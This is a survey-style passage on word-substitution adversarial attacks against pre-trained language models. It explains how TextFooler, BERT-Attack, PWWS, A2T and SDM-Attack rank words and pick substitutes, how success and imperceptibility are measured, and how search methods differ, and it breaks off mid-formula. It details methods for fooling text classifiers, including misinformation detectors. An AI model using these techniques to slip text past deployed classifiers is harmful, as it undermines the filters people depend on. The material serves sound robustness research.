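# Two-Stage and Joint Word-Substitution Attacks on Pre-Trained Language Models: Attack Success and Imperceptibility

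## Word-substitution attacks and how they are scored

A word-substitution attack replaces a few words of a text so that a language model misjudges it but a person still understands it the same way. Most of these attacks target models that classify text, such as film reviews as positive or negative, or news stories by topic. Morris, Lifland and colleagues showed in *TextAttack* (2020) that changing one word can be enough. A sentiment classifier built on BERT rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence when "spotless" replaced "perfect".

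BERT is a pre-trained language model, a network that learns from a large body of general text before developers adapt it to a particular task. They usually fine-tune it by adding a small output layer that gives each category a probability, then continuing the training on labelled examples. The model predicts the category with the highest probability. Larger generative models can also classify text, with or without this extra training. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 to answer with a digit that stands for a category. They gave another copy only a prompt asking for 0 if a review was negative and 1 if it was positive, an approach known as zero-shot use. The victim model is the model that an attack tries to make err.

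*Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks by how much access the attacker has to the victim model. Gradient-based (white-box) attacks need the model's internals to compute how a small change in each word's representation would change the output. Score-based attacks need only the output probabilities, and decision-based attacks need only the predicted label. Blind attacks use no information about the victim. The level of access matters for any method that ranks words by importance. If deleting a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.95, a score-based attacker can measure the drop, but an attacker who sees only labels sees "positive" both times. An attack's efficiency is usually measured by the number of queries, or calls to the victim, that it makes.

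### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack*, which is also the name of a software library, describes every attack by four parts. The goal is usually any wrong label (an untargeted attack), but sometimes one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A source of candidate substitutes supplies possible replacements for each original word. Constraints are tests the altered text must pass, such as a minimum similarity to the original. The search method decides which altered texts to try on the victim, and in what order. Of the 16 published attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt from these parts, half use the same search method, which ranks the words by importance and then replaces them greedily.

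Attackers can take candidate substitutes from a thesaurus such as WordNet, which lists synonyms. They can also use word vectors, which represent words as points in a space, and choose a word's near neighbours. For this they often use "counter-fitted" vectors, which have been adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. A third source is a language model, which can generate words that fit the gap. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, used HowNet, a database that labels each word sense with basic units of meaning called sememes, and let words with matching labels replace each other. For "pie" in one film review, they found no substitutes in WordNet but 63 in HowNet, including "cake" and "pizza" but also "cheese" and "ham".

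These choices set the size of the search space, the collection of all altered texts an attack may consider. If a text has W words and each has T substitutes, every word can take T + 1 forms, counting the original. As Yoo, Morris and colleagues note in *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), the number of altered texts is then

(T + 1)^W − 1,

where the 1 subtracted is the unchanged text. Take "Perfect performance by the actor", leave "by" and "the" alone, and allow two substitutes for each of the other three words. That gives 3³ − 1 = 26 altered texts, few enough to try them all.

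The search space, meaning all the possible altered versions of a sentence, grows quickly with the number of substitutes per word. SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences, averages 17 words a sentence. With three substitutes per word, roughly what Zang and colleagues got from WordNet on SST-2, a 17-word sentence has about 17 billion altered versions. With eleven, roughly what they got from HowNet, it has about 2.2 quintillion. Switching from WordNet to HowNet thus multiplied the space by about 130 million before any constraint applied. It also raised the success rate of the same greedy search against BERT from 64.6% to 74.8%. A bigger space gives any search more chances, so comparisons of search methods can mislead when the spaces differ. Yoo and colleagues add that a bigger space amounts to a looser definition of an acceptable change, and that researchers who propose a new search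 method often change the space too.

### Why no substitution is invisible

The term "imperceptible" comes from work on images, where an attacker can change pixels by amounts too small for the eye to see. Some text attacks are also invisible, and *Antares-Smaug* (2026) covers attacks on the character encoding that leave the displayed text unchanged. A word substitution, however, is always visible, so imperceptibility has to mean something weaker, namely that the change keeps the meaning and grammar and does not make a reader suspect tampering.

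*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides the constraints on adversarial text into four kinds and illustrates each with an altered version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the constraint on grammar. Overlap constraints limit how many characters can differ from the original, so a line full of misspellings such as "5umm3r's" fails even if a reader can decode it. Non-suspicion requires that the text look unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning but fails this constraint, because anyone who knows the period would suspect that the line had been changed.

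The constraints that matter depend on the attacker's situation. A clumsy phrase that would pass in a child's homework would stand out in an academic paper. People who download a pirated document may know that someone altered it to get past a filter and not care, as long as they can read it. In attacks that swap whole words, a cap on the share of words changed usually serves as the overlap constraint.

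A substitution that keeps a sentence's meaning normally keeps its correct label too, but not always. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English. In an example from Zang and colleagues, an attack changes "she" to "he" to mislead a gender classifier. This changes the correct label, so the victim model's new prediction is not an error.

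### Three things that "joint" can mean

In a two-stage attack, the attacker first ranks the words of the original text, typically by deleting or masking each one and measuring how much the probability of the correct label falls. The attacker then replaces words in that order until the label changes. The standard example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). In *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) call this framework "detached" and propose an alternative, SDM-Attack. They object that the ranking is based on the original text, so it is out of date after the first replacement.

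Suppose a review calls a film "funny and charming". Deleting either word alone hardly changes the prediction, because the other still supports it, so both words rank low. But once "funny" is gone, the prediction may depend entirely on "charming", and a ranking made at the start cannot reflect that change.

Two-stage and joint attacks differ in three ways, which need not occur together. One is whether the order in which the attack replaces words is fixed at the start or changes as the text changes. Full greedy search, which Yoo and colleagues tested, reconsiders all the remaining words after every replacement.

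Attacks also differ in whether they choose a word and its substitute separately or as a pair. A word can be very important to the victim model's prediction and still have no substitute that weakens that prediction. Full greedy search avoids this problem by scoring each pair directly. SDM-Attack updates its choice of word at every step but still picks the word before its substitute. PWWS, an older attack, decides at the start the order in which it will replace words, but its ranking takes into account the effect of each word's best substitute.

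Attacks can use meaning and fluency either as filters that discard bad candidates or as part of what the search tries to improve. Fang and colleagues fault earlier attacks for filtering only at the end. That is a little unfair to TextFooler, which checks similarity at every replacement and, when several candidates change the label, keeps the one most similar to the original. However, similarity does not affect TextFooler's ranking. SDM-Attack rewards its search for lowering the probability of the correct label and penalises it for losing fluency or similarity. *LBA* (2026) goes further by maximising the quality of the altered text, with a changed label as a requirement.

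| Attack | Order of words | Word and substitute | Meaning and fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Fixed at the start | Chosen separately | Filter; similarity also decides between successful candidates |
| PWWS | Fixed at the start | Ranking includes each word's best substitute | Left to the thesaurus |
| Full greedy search | Updated after each change | Chosen as a pair | Filter |
| SDM-Attack | Updated after each change | Chosen separately | Part of the reward, with filters as well |

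If SDM-Attack beats TextFooler, the reason could be the updated order or the different treatment of quality, and the headline numbers alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

The term "two-stage" is ambiguous. Zang and colleagues divide every word-level attack into two steps, preparing the candidate sets and then searching among the combinations. An attack that prepares its candidates in advance can therefore still be joint. Liang and colleagues use the more usual stages of finding words and then replacing them. TextFooler scores each word alone in the first stage, but they look for a set of words that together keep the prediction from changing, so their two-stage attack still accounts for how words interact.

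### Counting successes

Researchers compute the attack success rate in several ways. Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts, and the victim model classifies 920 of them correctly before the attack and 92 after it. The attack has changed 828 correct predictions into wrong ones.

An attack that reduces the number of texts a victim model classifies correctly from 920 to 92 out of 1,000 has a different success rate under each of three papers' formulas. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) divides the loss of accuracy by the original accuracy, which gives 828/920, or 90%. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts the accuracy after the attack from the accuracy before it, which gives 92.0 − 9.2 = 82.8%. *LimeAttack* (2023) divides the number of texts whose final prediction is wrong by the size of the whole dataset. If the 80 texts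 that the victim misclassified before the attack are left in, they count as successes too, and the result is 90.8%.

The gap between the two success rates is no smaller in practice. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB, a set of long film reviews, from 90.9% to 13.6%. The success rate is 77.3% if it is measured as the drop in accuracy, and 85.0% if that drop is divided by the original accuracy. Readers can calculate either rate because the paper reports both accuracies.

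When the victim model is often wrong before any attack, the choice of formula can greatly change what a success rate means. Liang and colleagues report a success rate of 93.5% against zero-shot Qwen2.5 on Yahoo, a set of questions that the model must sort into ten topics. The model classified only 23.7% of these questions correctly before the attack. If the 93.5% follows the LimeAttack formula as written, it includes 76.3 percentage points of mistakes that the model had already made, and the attack overturned about 73% of the correct answers. If it covers only correctly classified questions, the attack overturned 93.5% of them. They describe the measure as "the proportion of successfully misclassified examples", in line with LimeAttack, and this wording fits both readings.

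The better denominator is the set of texts that the victim classifies correctly before the attack. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) explains that including misclassified texts would mix the model's ordinary accuracy with its resistance to attack. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) include this restriction in their definition in *OASIS*. Most experiments attack about 1,000 texts, so at a success rate near 90%, sampling error alone gives a margin of roughly two percentage points either way. To avoid selection bias in such samples, *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) uses all 44,237 correctly classified test texts.

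All of these rates count a text as a success once it passes the attack's own automatic constraints, even if a person would not accept it. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) therefore adds an estimated "real" success rate, which counts only the altered texts that readers would take to mean the same as the original. If an attack has a nominal rate of 90% and readers would accept half of its successful texts, its real rate is 45%.

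### Measuring the damage to the text

The modification rate is the share of words that differ between the original and the altered text:

modification rate = (number of positions where the words differ) / (number of words in the text).

The percentage of words replaced is easy to compute but crude. One replacement in an eight-word sentence is 12.5%, while the same percentage of a 215-word review is about 27 replacements. Liang and colleagues excluded SST-2 sentences of ten tokens or fewer because the cap left too little room for replacements. The measure also treats all replacements alike. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" in Shakespeare's line counts as 12.5%, just as a harmless synonym would.

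To check whether an attack preserves meaning, researchers mostly use a semantic similarity score. An encoder, often Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. Morris and colleagues report in their paper on constraints that this encoder's scores have a correlation of 0.782 with human judgements on a standard benchmark of sentence pairs. That correlation is fairly strong, but a text can still score high when its meaning has changed. On long texts the score may barely move. When Liang and colleagues compared six attacks on Yelp reviews, all six had similarities between 99.3% and 99.5%, although some changed three times as many words as others. Scores from different encoders also aren't directly comparable. Belde and colleagues use another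 model, so their scores can't be compared directly with those for TextFooler.

Perplexity stands in for fluency. A language model such as GPT-2 reads the text from left to right and gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability in view of what came before. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)).

Predictable text has low perplexity. Yoo and colleagues report the percentage change in perplexity from the original to the altered text, which is more informative than the raw value because some originals are already unpredictable. Perplexity can rise because a substitution breaks the grammar or because the new word is correct but rare, and the measure does not distinguish the two. Some researchers therefore also count errors with a grammar checker.

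Human ratings are the most direct evidence, but the results depend on what judges are asked. Jin and colleagues asked judges to rate grammar from 1 to 5, to classify a shuffled mix of original and altered texts, and to say whether each original and its altered version were similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, Morris and colleagues object to asking about similarity because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. They propose asking whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and requiring an average of at least 4.

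Zang and colleagues use a less strict standard. They call an attack valid if the altered text keeps its true label, which they test by having people classify it. A negative review can therefore pass even if its reasons for being negative change entirely. Their human judges agreed with the official labels on only 90% of the unaltered sentences, so a validity rate of, say, 72% should be compared with 90% rather than 100%.

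### Averages over successes alone

Most published modification rates and similarity scores cover only the texts on which the attack succeeded, because a failed attack yields no adversarial text to measure. But this makes an attack that succeeds only on easy texts look better than it is.

Suppose two attacks are run on the same 100 texts. Attack A fools the victim model on 50 easy texts, changing 5% of the words in each. Attack B makes the same changes to those 50 and also succeeds on 30 harder texts by changing 20% of their words. B's average is (50 × 5 + 30 × 20)/80, or about 10.6%. In a table of results, B appears to change about twice the percentage of words that A does, although both made the same changes to every text on which A succeeded.

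Fang and colleagues suspect this effect in their own results. On news articles, the gradient-guided attack A2T changed fewer words than SDM-Attack (13.5% against 15.3%) and had higher similarity (0.57 against 0.53), but it succeeded on fewer texts (53.7% against 77.9%). They conjecture that A2T succeeds only on the simpler inputs. They do not test this, which would require comparing the attacks on the texts where both succeeded.

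Even when two attacks have equal success rates, their averages may cover different texts, because each can fool the victim on 80% of texts without fooling it on the same 80%. Chen and colleagues built their method on this observation, running several attacks in sequence so that later ones can succeed on texts where earlier ones failed. Average query counts have the same weakness when they leave out failures, since an attack may use thousands of queries on a text and still fail. Leaving out failures normally favours the attack with the lower success rate. So when an attack succeeds more often and also changes fewer words on average, its advantage is unlikely to come from easy texts.

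## TextFooler and BERT-Attack: ranking the words first, replacing them second

Researchers who propose a joint attack usually compare it with TextFooler, BERT-Attack or both. These two-stage attacks differ mainly in where they get substitutes and when they check that the meaning is preserved.

### TextFooler

TextFooler is a score-based attack. It starts by deleting each word of the text in turn and querying the victim with what is left. For a text X with correct label Y, the importance of a word w is

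I(w) = P(Y | X) − P(Y | X without w).

If deleting a word changes the predicted label to Z, the attack adds the rise in Z's probability to the word's score. Suppose the victim model gives a review a probability of 0.9 of being positive and 0.1 of being negative, and deleting "wonderful" changes these to 0.3 and 0.7. The word scores (0.9 − 0.3) + (0.7 − 0.1) = 1.2. A word whose deletion only lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.6 scores 0.3. The extra term moves words whose deletion changes the prediction to the top of the list.

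TextFooler then removes stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar. It takes the remaining words in order of importance and treats each one as follows:

1. It collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors, keeping only those with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
2. It discards neighbours that are a different part of speech.
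3. It puts each remaining neighbour into the text and discards those that bring the similarity score from the Universal Sentence Encoder below a threshold.
4. It looks at the victim's predictions for the candidates that are left. If any of them changes the label, it keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the probability of the correct label the most, and moves on to the next word. If no candidate lowers that probability, the word stays as it was.

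Jin and colleagues describe the similarity check in two ways. In their prose, it compares each candidate text with the original, but in their pseudocode, it compares each candidate with the text as altered so far. Under the pseudocode, ten replacements could each pass the check and together leave the text far from the original. The check does remove some bad substitutes. The attack changed "melrose place" to "melrose spot" with the check and to "melrose mise" without it.

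TextFooler needs 200 queries to rank the words in a 200-word text, one per deleted word, and then at most 50 for each word it attacks. Ten changes therefore take at most 700 queries if every word it tries yields a change, but in practice some don't. On IMDB, the reviews averaged 215 words and the attack changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 per review. Ranking and 13 full candidate sets would take 865 queries, but the average was 1,134. The extra queries probably come from words that TextFooler tried without making a change, and perhaps also from failed attacks, which go through the whole list of ranked words.

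Over a thousand queries for one review may be a practical obstacle. In *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, Li and Yang (2022) estimated that 1,000 queries of 500 characters each would cost between $0.50 and $1 on Google's commercial text service. They also noted that so many queries could look suspicious to whoever runs the victim model.

### BERT-Attack

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) kept the same plan but took the substitutes from BERT. Before fine-tuning, BERT is a masked language model, trained to predict words hidden behind a mask token from the words on both sides. One copy of BERT can therefore be used to generate substitutes that might fool another copy fine-tuned as a classifier.

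BERT-Attack ranks words by replacing each one with the mask token, instead of deleting it, and recording how far the victim's score for the correct label falls. It then attacks only the highest-ranked words. According to correspondence with the author quoted in TextAttack's code, the cut-off is 40% of the words for most datasets. The author called this setting trivial because most attacks need only a few changes.

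To find substitutes, BERT-Attack runs the whole unmasked text through BERT once and takes the K most probable words at each position, with K set to 48. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit equally well. Leaving "cat" in the input makes BERT more likely to predict words close to it in meaning. Masking would also require a separate pass through BERT for every word.

BERT splits rare words into pieces, so BERT-Attack combines the K predictions for each piece, ranks the combinations by perplexity and keeps the best K. With K = 48, a word in three pieces has 48³ = 110,592 combinations. Li and colleagues nevertheless measured 16 seconds per IMDB review, against 42 for TextFooler. The developers of the TextAttack library warn that their version is "super slow". It now uses 8 candidates by default instead of 48, which makes the default attack more limited than the published one.

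The attack then drops stop words and, for sentiment tasks, any antonyms it finds in a dictionary, because a masked language model does not distinguish antonyms from synonyms. It queries the victim with each remaining candidate and stops at the first that changes the label. If none does, it keeps the one that lowers the score most and moves to the next word. It checks neither part of speech nor sentence similarity during the search. According to the correspondence in TextAttack, the researchers discarded texts with low similarity only after generating all of them. They used thresholds of 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs.

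Both teams fine-tuned the standard BERT of the time, which has 110 million parameters, on each dataset and then attacked it. The figures below come from the comparison by Li and colleagues. The AG's News task is to sort news stories into four topics, and the Fake News task is to separate real articles from invented ones. In SNLI, the model classifies whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the attack alters the second sentence.

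| Dataset | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | Words changed | Queries | After BERT-Attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.6% | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| Fake News | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |
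| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 |

BERT-Attack did better than TextFooler everywhere except in after-attack accuracy on SNLI, where the sentences average eight words. The two attacks rank words in almost the same way, so most of BERT-Attack's advantage must come from its substitutes and looser checks. One successful change turned "i highly recommend it" into "i inordinately recommend it", and Li and colleagues admit that some substitutes are antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it. The advantage disappeared when Fang and colleagues later ran both attacks on Yelp under the same constraints. BERT-Attack had a success rate of 89.8% and changed 12.4% of the words, while TextFooler had a success rate of 90.5% and changed 9.0%.

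### PWWS and A2T

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) slightly before TextFooler, in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. Its design is between the two-stage and joint designs.

For every word, PWWS looks up synonyms in WordNet. If the word is a name, it also considers a name of the same type (a place for a place, say) that is common in texts with other labels. It tries each candidate in the original text and keeps the one that lowers the probability of the correct label the most. That drop is the word's gain, G(w). Separately, the attack replaces the word with an unknown-word token and measures the drop, which is the word's saliency, S(w). The ranking score is

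H(w) = softmax(S)(w) × G(w),

where softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. PWWS sorts the words by H and puts in the substitutes it has already chosen, one after another, until the label changes.

Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.30 and its best synonym gains 0.05, while another has a saliency of 0.10 and a synonym that gains 0.20. Ranking by saliency alone puts the first word ahead. Under softmax, however, its weight is only e^(0.30 − 0.10), or about 1.22, times that of the second. Multiplying by the gains gives relative scores of about 0.06 and 0.20, which reverses the order. Softmax shrinks the differences between saliencies so much that the gain usually determines the ranking.

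PWWS does all this on the original text, so it settles both the order and the substitutes before the first replacement. It also has to query the model for every synonym of every word at the start. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) lists baseline results on news articles. PWWS used 2,071 queries per article against BERT and 2,045 against an older kind of network, while TextFooler used 661 and 544. The PWWS count hardly depends on the victim model, as one would expect of an attack that makes most of its queries before it changes anything.

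A2T goes the other way and makes the ranking as cheap as possible. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, wanted to generate large numbers of altered texts for training more robust models, and they had access to the victim's internals. They score a word by the size of the gradient of the victim's loss (its error on the correct label) with respect to the word's vector e:

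I(w) = ‖∇ₑ L‖₁,

the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. If BERT has split the word, they average over the pieces. One pass forward through the victim and one back give the scores for all the words at once. In their test on 1,000 IMDB reviews with BERT as the victim, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds. With the gradient ranking it took 8,760. A2T itself, which also uses a smaller model for the similarity check, took 5,988.

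A large gradient shows that the loss is sensitive to the word, but not which replacement would raise it. For a small change, the rise in loss is roughly the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the new word's vector and the old one's. If none of the available synonyms moves the vector in the gradient's direction, replacing the word raises the loss little or not at all, even if the gradient is large. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) identifies this as the drawback of ranking words by gradient size alone.

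### The case against ranking first

Fang and colleagues object that the ranking is out of date after the first change, as in the "funny and charming" review. TextFooler also never undoes a replacement, even if later ones have made it unnecessary. This must happen in some texts, but none of the experiments described so far measures how often. An attacker could keep the ranking current by ranking the words again before each change. For ten changes to a 200-word text, that takes 200 + 199 + … + 191 = 1,955 ranking queries instead of 200, which Fang and colleagues concede is burdensome. An attacker with gradients would need much less computation, only ten forward and backward passes.

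Another objection is that an important word may have no useful substitute. Ren and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, though on older kinds of network rather than BERT. They compared PWWS with an attack that ranked words by saliency alone and one that took them in reading order. All three attacks replaced each word with the most damaging WordNet synonym. On IMDB reviews, against a convolutional network, reading order reduced accuracy to 10.0% after replacing 15.1% of the words, saliency order reduced it to 9.6% after replacing 14.4%, and PWWS reduced it to 5.5% after replacing only 3.8%.

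Ranking words by saliency was hardly better than not ranking them, but taking the substitutes into account cut the number of replacements by almost three quarters. The reductions were smaller for the other victim models and datasets, between about 12% and 28%. Some of the benefit may come from swapping names, which the other attacks apparently could not do. In one review, the saliency attack changed 16 words, including "sleep" to "quietus" and "nose" to "nozzle". PWWS changed only the "10" in the reviewer's score of "1/10", replacing it with "7", which is not a synonym.

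Finally, Fang and colleagues also object that the ranking ignores meaning and fluency, so an attack can use queries on a top-ranked word whose useful substitutes all fail the filters. BERT-Attack is more vulnerable to this than TextFooler. If it checks similarity only once the text is finished, one bad substitute can make an otherwise successful attack fail, even if another candidate for the same word would have passed. TextFooler rejects the bad candidate immediately and can choose another.

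In Jin and colleagues' tests against BERT on IMDB, adding the similarity check raised the share of words TextFooler changed from 4.0% to 6.1% and the number of queries from 884 to 1,134. It also raised similarity to the original from 0.82 to 0.86. Any filter makes an attack harder, however, so these figures do not show how much of the extra work TextFooler would avoid if its ranking took similarity into account.

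### Why attackers still rank first

The best reply to these objections is that ranking the words once takes few queries and often works well enough. Scoring every substitute for every word in a 200-word text, with 50 candidates per word, would take 10,000 queries before the first change. TextFooler can make ten changes with 700 queries. Yoo and colleagues' benchmark of search methods recommends greedy attacks with a word ranking when time is short or the texts are long.

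A crude ranking can also be much better than none. When Jin and colleagues had TextFooler replace randomly chosen words, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% on short film reviews, compared with 11.5% under the normal attack, and 80.8% on AG's News, compared with 12.5%. Li and colleagues found a smaller effect for BERT-Attack on MNLI, where accuracy was 7.9% with the normal order, 20.2% with a random order, and still only 27.2% even when the attack started from the least important words.

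The two tests differ in how many words the attack could change. Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words at its usual level, so a random order wasted some of the allowed changes. The BERT-Attack test let the share grow, and it rose from 8.8% with the normal order to 12.2% with a random order and 15.0% with the reversed order. An attack that can change more words can make up for much of a bad order, but it alters the text more heavily. This may also be why reading order did so well in the PWWS experiment.

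Other researchers have kept the ranking step but reduced the number of queries it needs. *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) trains a separate network on data similar to the victim's, such as restaurant reviews when the victim classifies film reviews. The network learns to pick out the words that best predict the label, and the attack ranks words by the network's scores instead of querying the victim. The paper reports success rates that match or beat those of the best existing attacks, with fewer queries.

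Li and Yang fit a simple statistical model (logistic regression) to all of the attacker's earlier queries, successful or not, to estimate which words tend to lead to a changed label. This only works for someone who attacks many texts on the same victim model. With the new ranking alone, TextFooler's average on IMDB fell from 1,134 queries to 430, and accuracy after the attack was slightly lower, at 12.1%. Skipping the deletion queries can account for only about 215 of the 704 queries saved, so most of the saving came from the replacement stage. Li and Yang do not discuss why, but a likely reason is that their ranking favours words whose replacement has worked before, whereas TextFooler's favours words whose deletion hurts the model's prediction. However, the share of words changed rose from 6.1% to 8.7%. Li and Yang also tried a shortcut for choosing substitutes, testing only the synonyms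 that lie in the same direction in word-vector space as the most damaging replacement so far. With both changes, the attack needed 404 queries and changed 6.1% of the words, the same share as the original TextFooler.

Researchers have kept ranking words first even as newer models have replaced the ones this step was designed for. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) still replaces each word with an unknown-word token to decide which words to attack. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) uses importance rankings for defense, to detect altered texts.

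### A repair: ranking by actual substitutes

Lewoniewski and colleagues kept the single ranking but changed what it measures. Their team, OpenFact, took part in a 2024 competition to fool classifiers that detect misinformation. They started from a version of BERT-Attack that ranks words by replacing each with an unknown-word token. In their own version, the attack tries 36 actual substitutes for each word and scores the word by the best of them:

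I(w) = max over substitutes s of [P(Y | X) − P(Y | X with s in place of w)].

This is the gain from PWWS without the saliency weight, and with substitutes from BERT instead of WordNet. A word with no useful substitute ranks low, even if it strongly affects the victim model's prediction.

The attack first replaces only the top-ranked word with its best substitute. If the label does not change, it tries the top two words, then the top three, and so on up to six or seven, while the number of candidates per word grows from 36 to 180. On a fact-checking task, the success rate rose from 78% to 97% against BERT and from 84% to 100% against RoBERTa, a closely related model.

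It is hard to tell how much the new ranking contributed to this, because the team did not test it by itself. After the first attempt, the attack also stopped filtering its substitutes, and in the last round it allowed digits and punctuation marks as replacements. When every attempt failed, the team used a different attack, a genetic algorithm that recombines altered texts. They also do not report the number of queries, which must be large, since ranking a 200-word text with 36 substitutes per word takes 7,200 queries.

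The repair deals with important words that have no useful substitute, but the order still comes from the original text and may no longer be right once some words have been replaced. Without the filter, the attack also does less to preserve meaning than the original attack. The team later moved to other methods, including a greedy search that picks the most damaging substitution at each step, and these scored better on the competition's combined measure of success and similarity. But human annotators judged that only 11% of the altered texts kept the original meaning, although the automatic similarity scores were between 0.68 and 0.86. In one of the team's examples, "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid".

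## A benchmark that changed only the search method

The OpenFact team changed its ranking and its filters together, so it is hard to tell which change raised the success rate. Yoo and colleagues found the same problem in much of the earlier work. For example, Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with an older genetic algorithm, although the two attacks filtered their texts differently. Yoo and colleagues therefore kept the candidates and constraints the same and changed only the search method. They used TextAttack, a library by Morris and colleagues, because it lets researchers replace one part of an attack without changing the others.

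The benchmark used three search spaces, with substitutes from counter-fitted word vectors, HowNet or WordNet. A substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered text needed a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original. The Universal Sentence Encoder measured this similarity for WordNet. BERTScore, which compares two texts by matching BERT's vectors for their words, measured it for the other two. In the word-vector space, the substitute's vector also needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word's, compared with 0.7 in TextFooler. No attack could change a stop word or change the same word twice.

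The benchmark tested attacks on BERT and on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. It used 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 texts from MR, a collection of short film reviews, for both models, and 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI for BERT only. Testing each of these five combinations of model and dataset with three search spaces gives 15 comparisons.

### How the search methods work

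All the methods score an altered text by how much it lowers the probability of the correct label. Greedy search tries every substitute for every word, keeps the best change, and then repeats this with the remaining words.

Suppose the correct label starts at a probability of 0.90 and the prediction flips when that probability falls below 0.50. The attacker can replace three words, and the effects of the replacements add up.

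| Word | Drop when deleted | Drop with its best substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 |

An attack that ranks words by deletion replaces A, then B, then C, lowering the probability to 0.85, 0.70 and finally 0.40. Greedy search replaces C first, which gives 0.60, and then B, which gives 0.45, so it needs two changes instead of three. If each word has four substitutes, the ranking attack uses 15 queries (3 for the deletions and 12 for the substitutes), while greedy search uses 20 (12 for the first change and 8 for the second). PWWS would also start with C, since its ranking includes each word's best substitute. Greedy search therefore needs fewer changes in this example because it tests substitutes before choosing the first word, and updating the order after each change doesn't reduce the number further.

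The difference in the number of queries grows with the length of the text. With W replaceable words and T substitutes for each, ranking takes W queries to order the words and at most W × T to replace them. Greedy search takes W × T queries for the first change, (W − 1) × T for the second, and so on, so its total can grow with W² × T. Most attacks stop long before that. An attack that needs k changes takes about W + kT queries with ranking and about kWT with greedy search. If a text is twice as long and needs twice as many changes, ranking takes about twice as many queries, while greedy search takes about four times as many.

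Greedy search can still miss the best combination of changes, because it keeps only the change that looks best at each step. Beam search keeps the best b texts at each step and extends all of them, which takes up to b times the computation. For example, with the same three words and one substitute each, changing only A gives 0.85, only B gives 0.75, and only C gives 0.60. This time the effects aren't additive. Changing A and B together gives 0.45, C and B gives 0.52, and C and A gives 0.55.

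Greedy search picks C, but neither second change then gets below 0.50, so it would need a third change, which might also fail. Beam search with a width of two keeps both C and the runner-up, B, and reaches 0.45 from B by replacing A. This takes seven queries, or six if the attack caches the result of changing B and C together, as TextAttack does. Greedy search's two failed rounds take five.

The other two methods work on a population of altered texts, 60 in the benchmark, for up to 20 rounds. The genetic algorithm draws pairs of parents, favouring texts that have lowered the correct label's probability the most. It combines each pair into a child, taking each word from one parent or the other, then replaces one randomly chosen word of the child with the best available substitute. The best text of each round passes unchanged to the next. With four substitutes per word, the substitutions require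 at most about 20 × 60 × 4 = 4,800 queries, however long the text is.

Particle swarm optimisation, which Zang and colleagues adapted to word substitution, calls each text a particle. A particle can copy words from the best version of itself so far and from the best text that any particle has found. Early on it mostly follows its own best version, and later the swarm's, so the search spreads out at first and then gathers. Each word position d has a "velocity" that sets the chance of copying:

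v_d ← ωv_d + (1 − ω)[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)].

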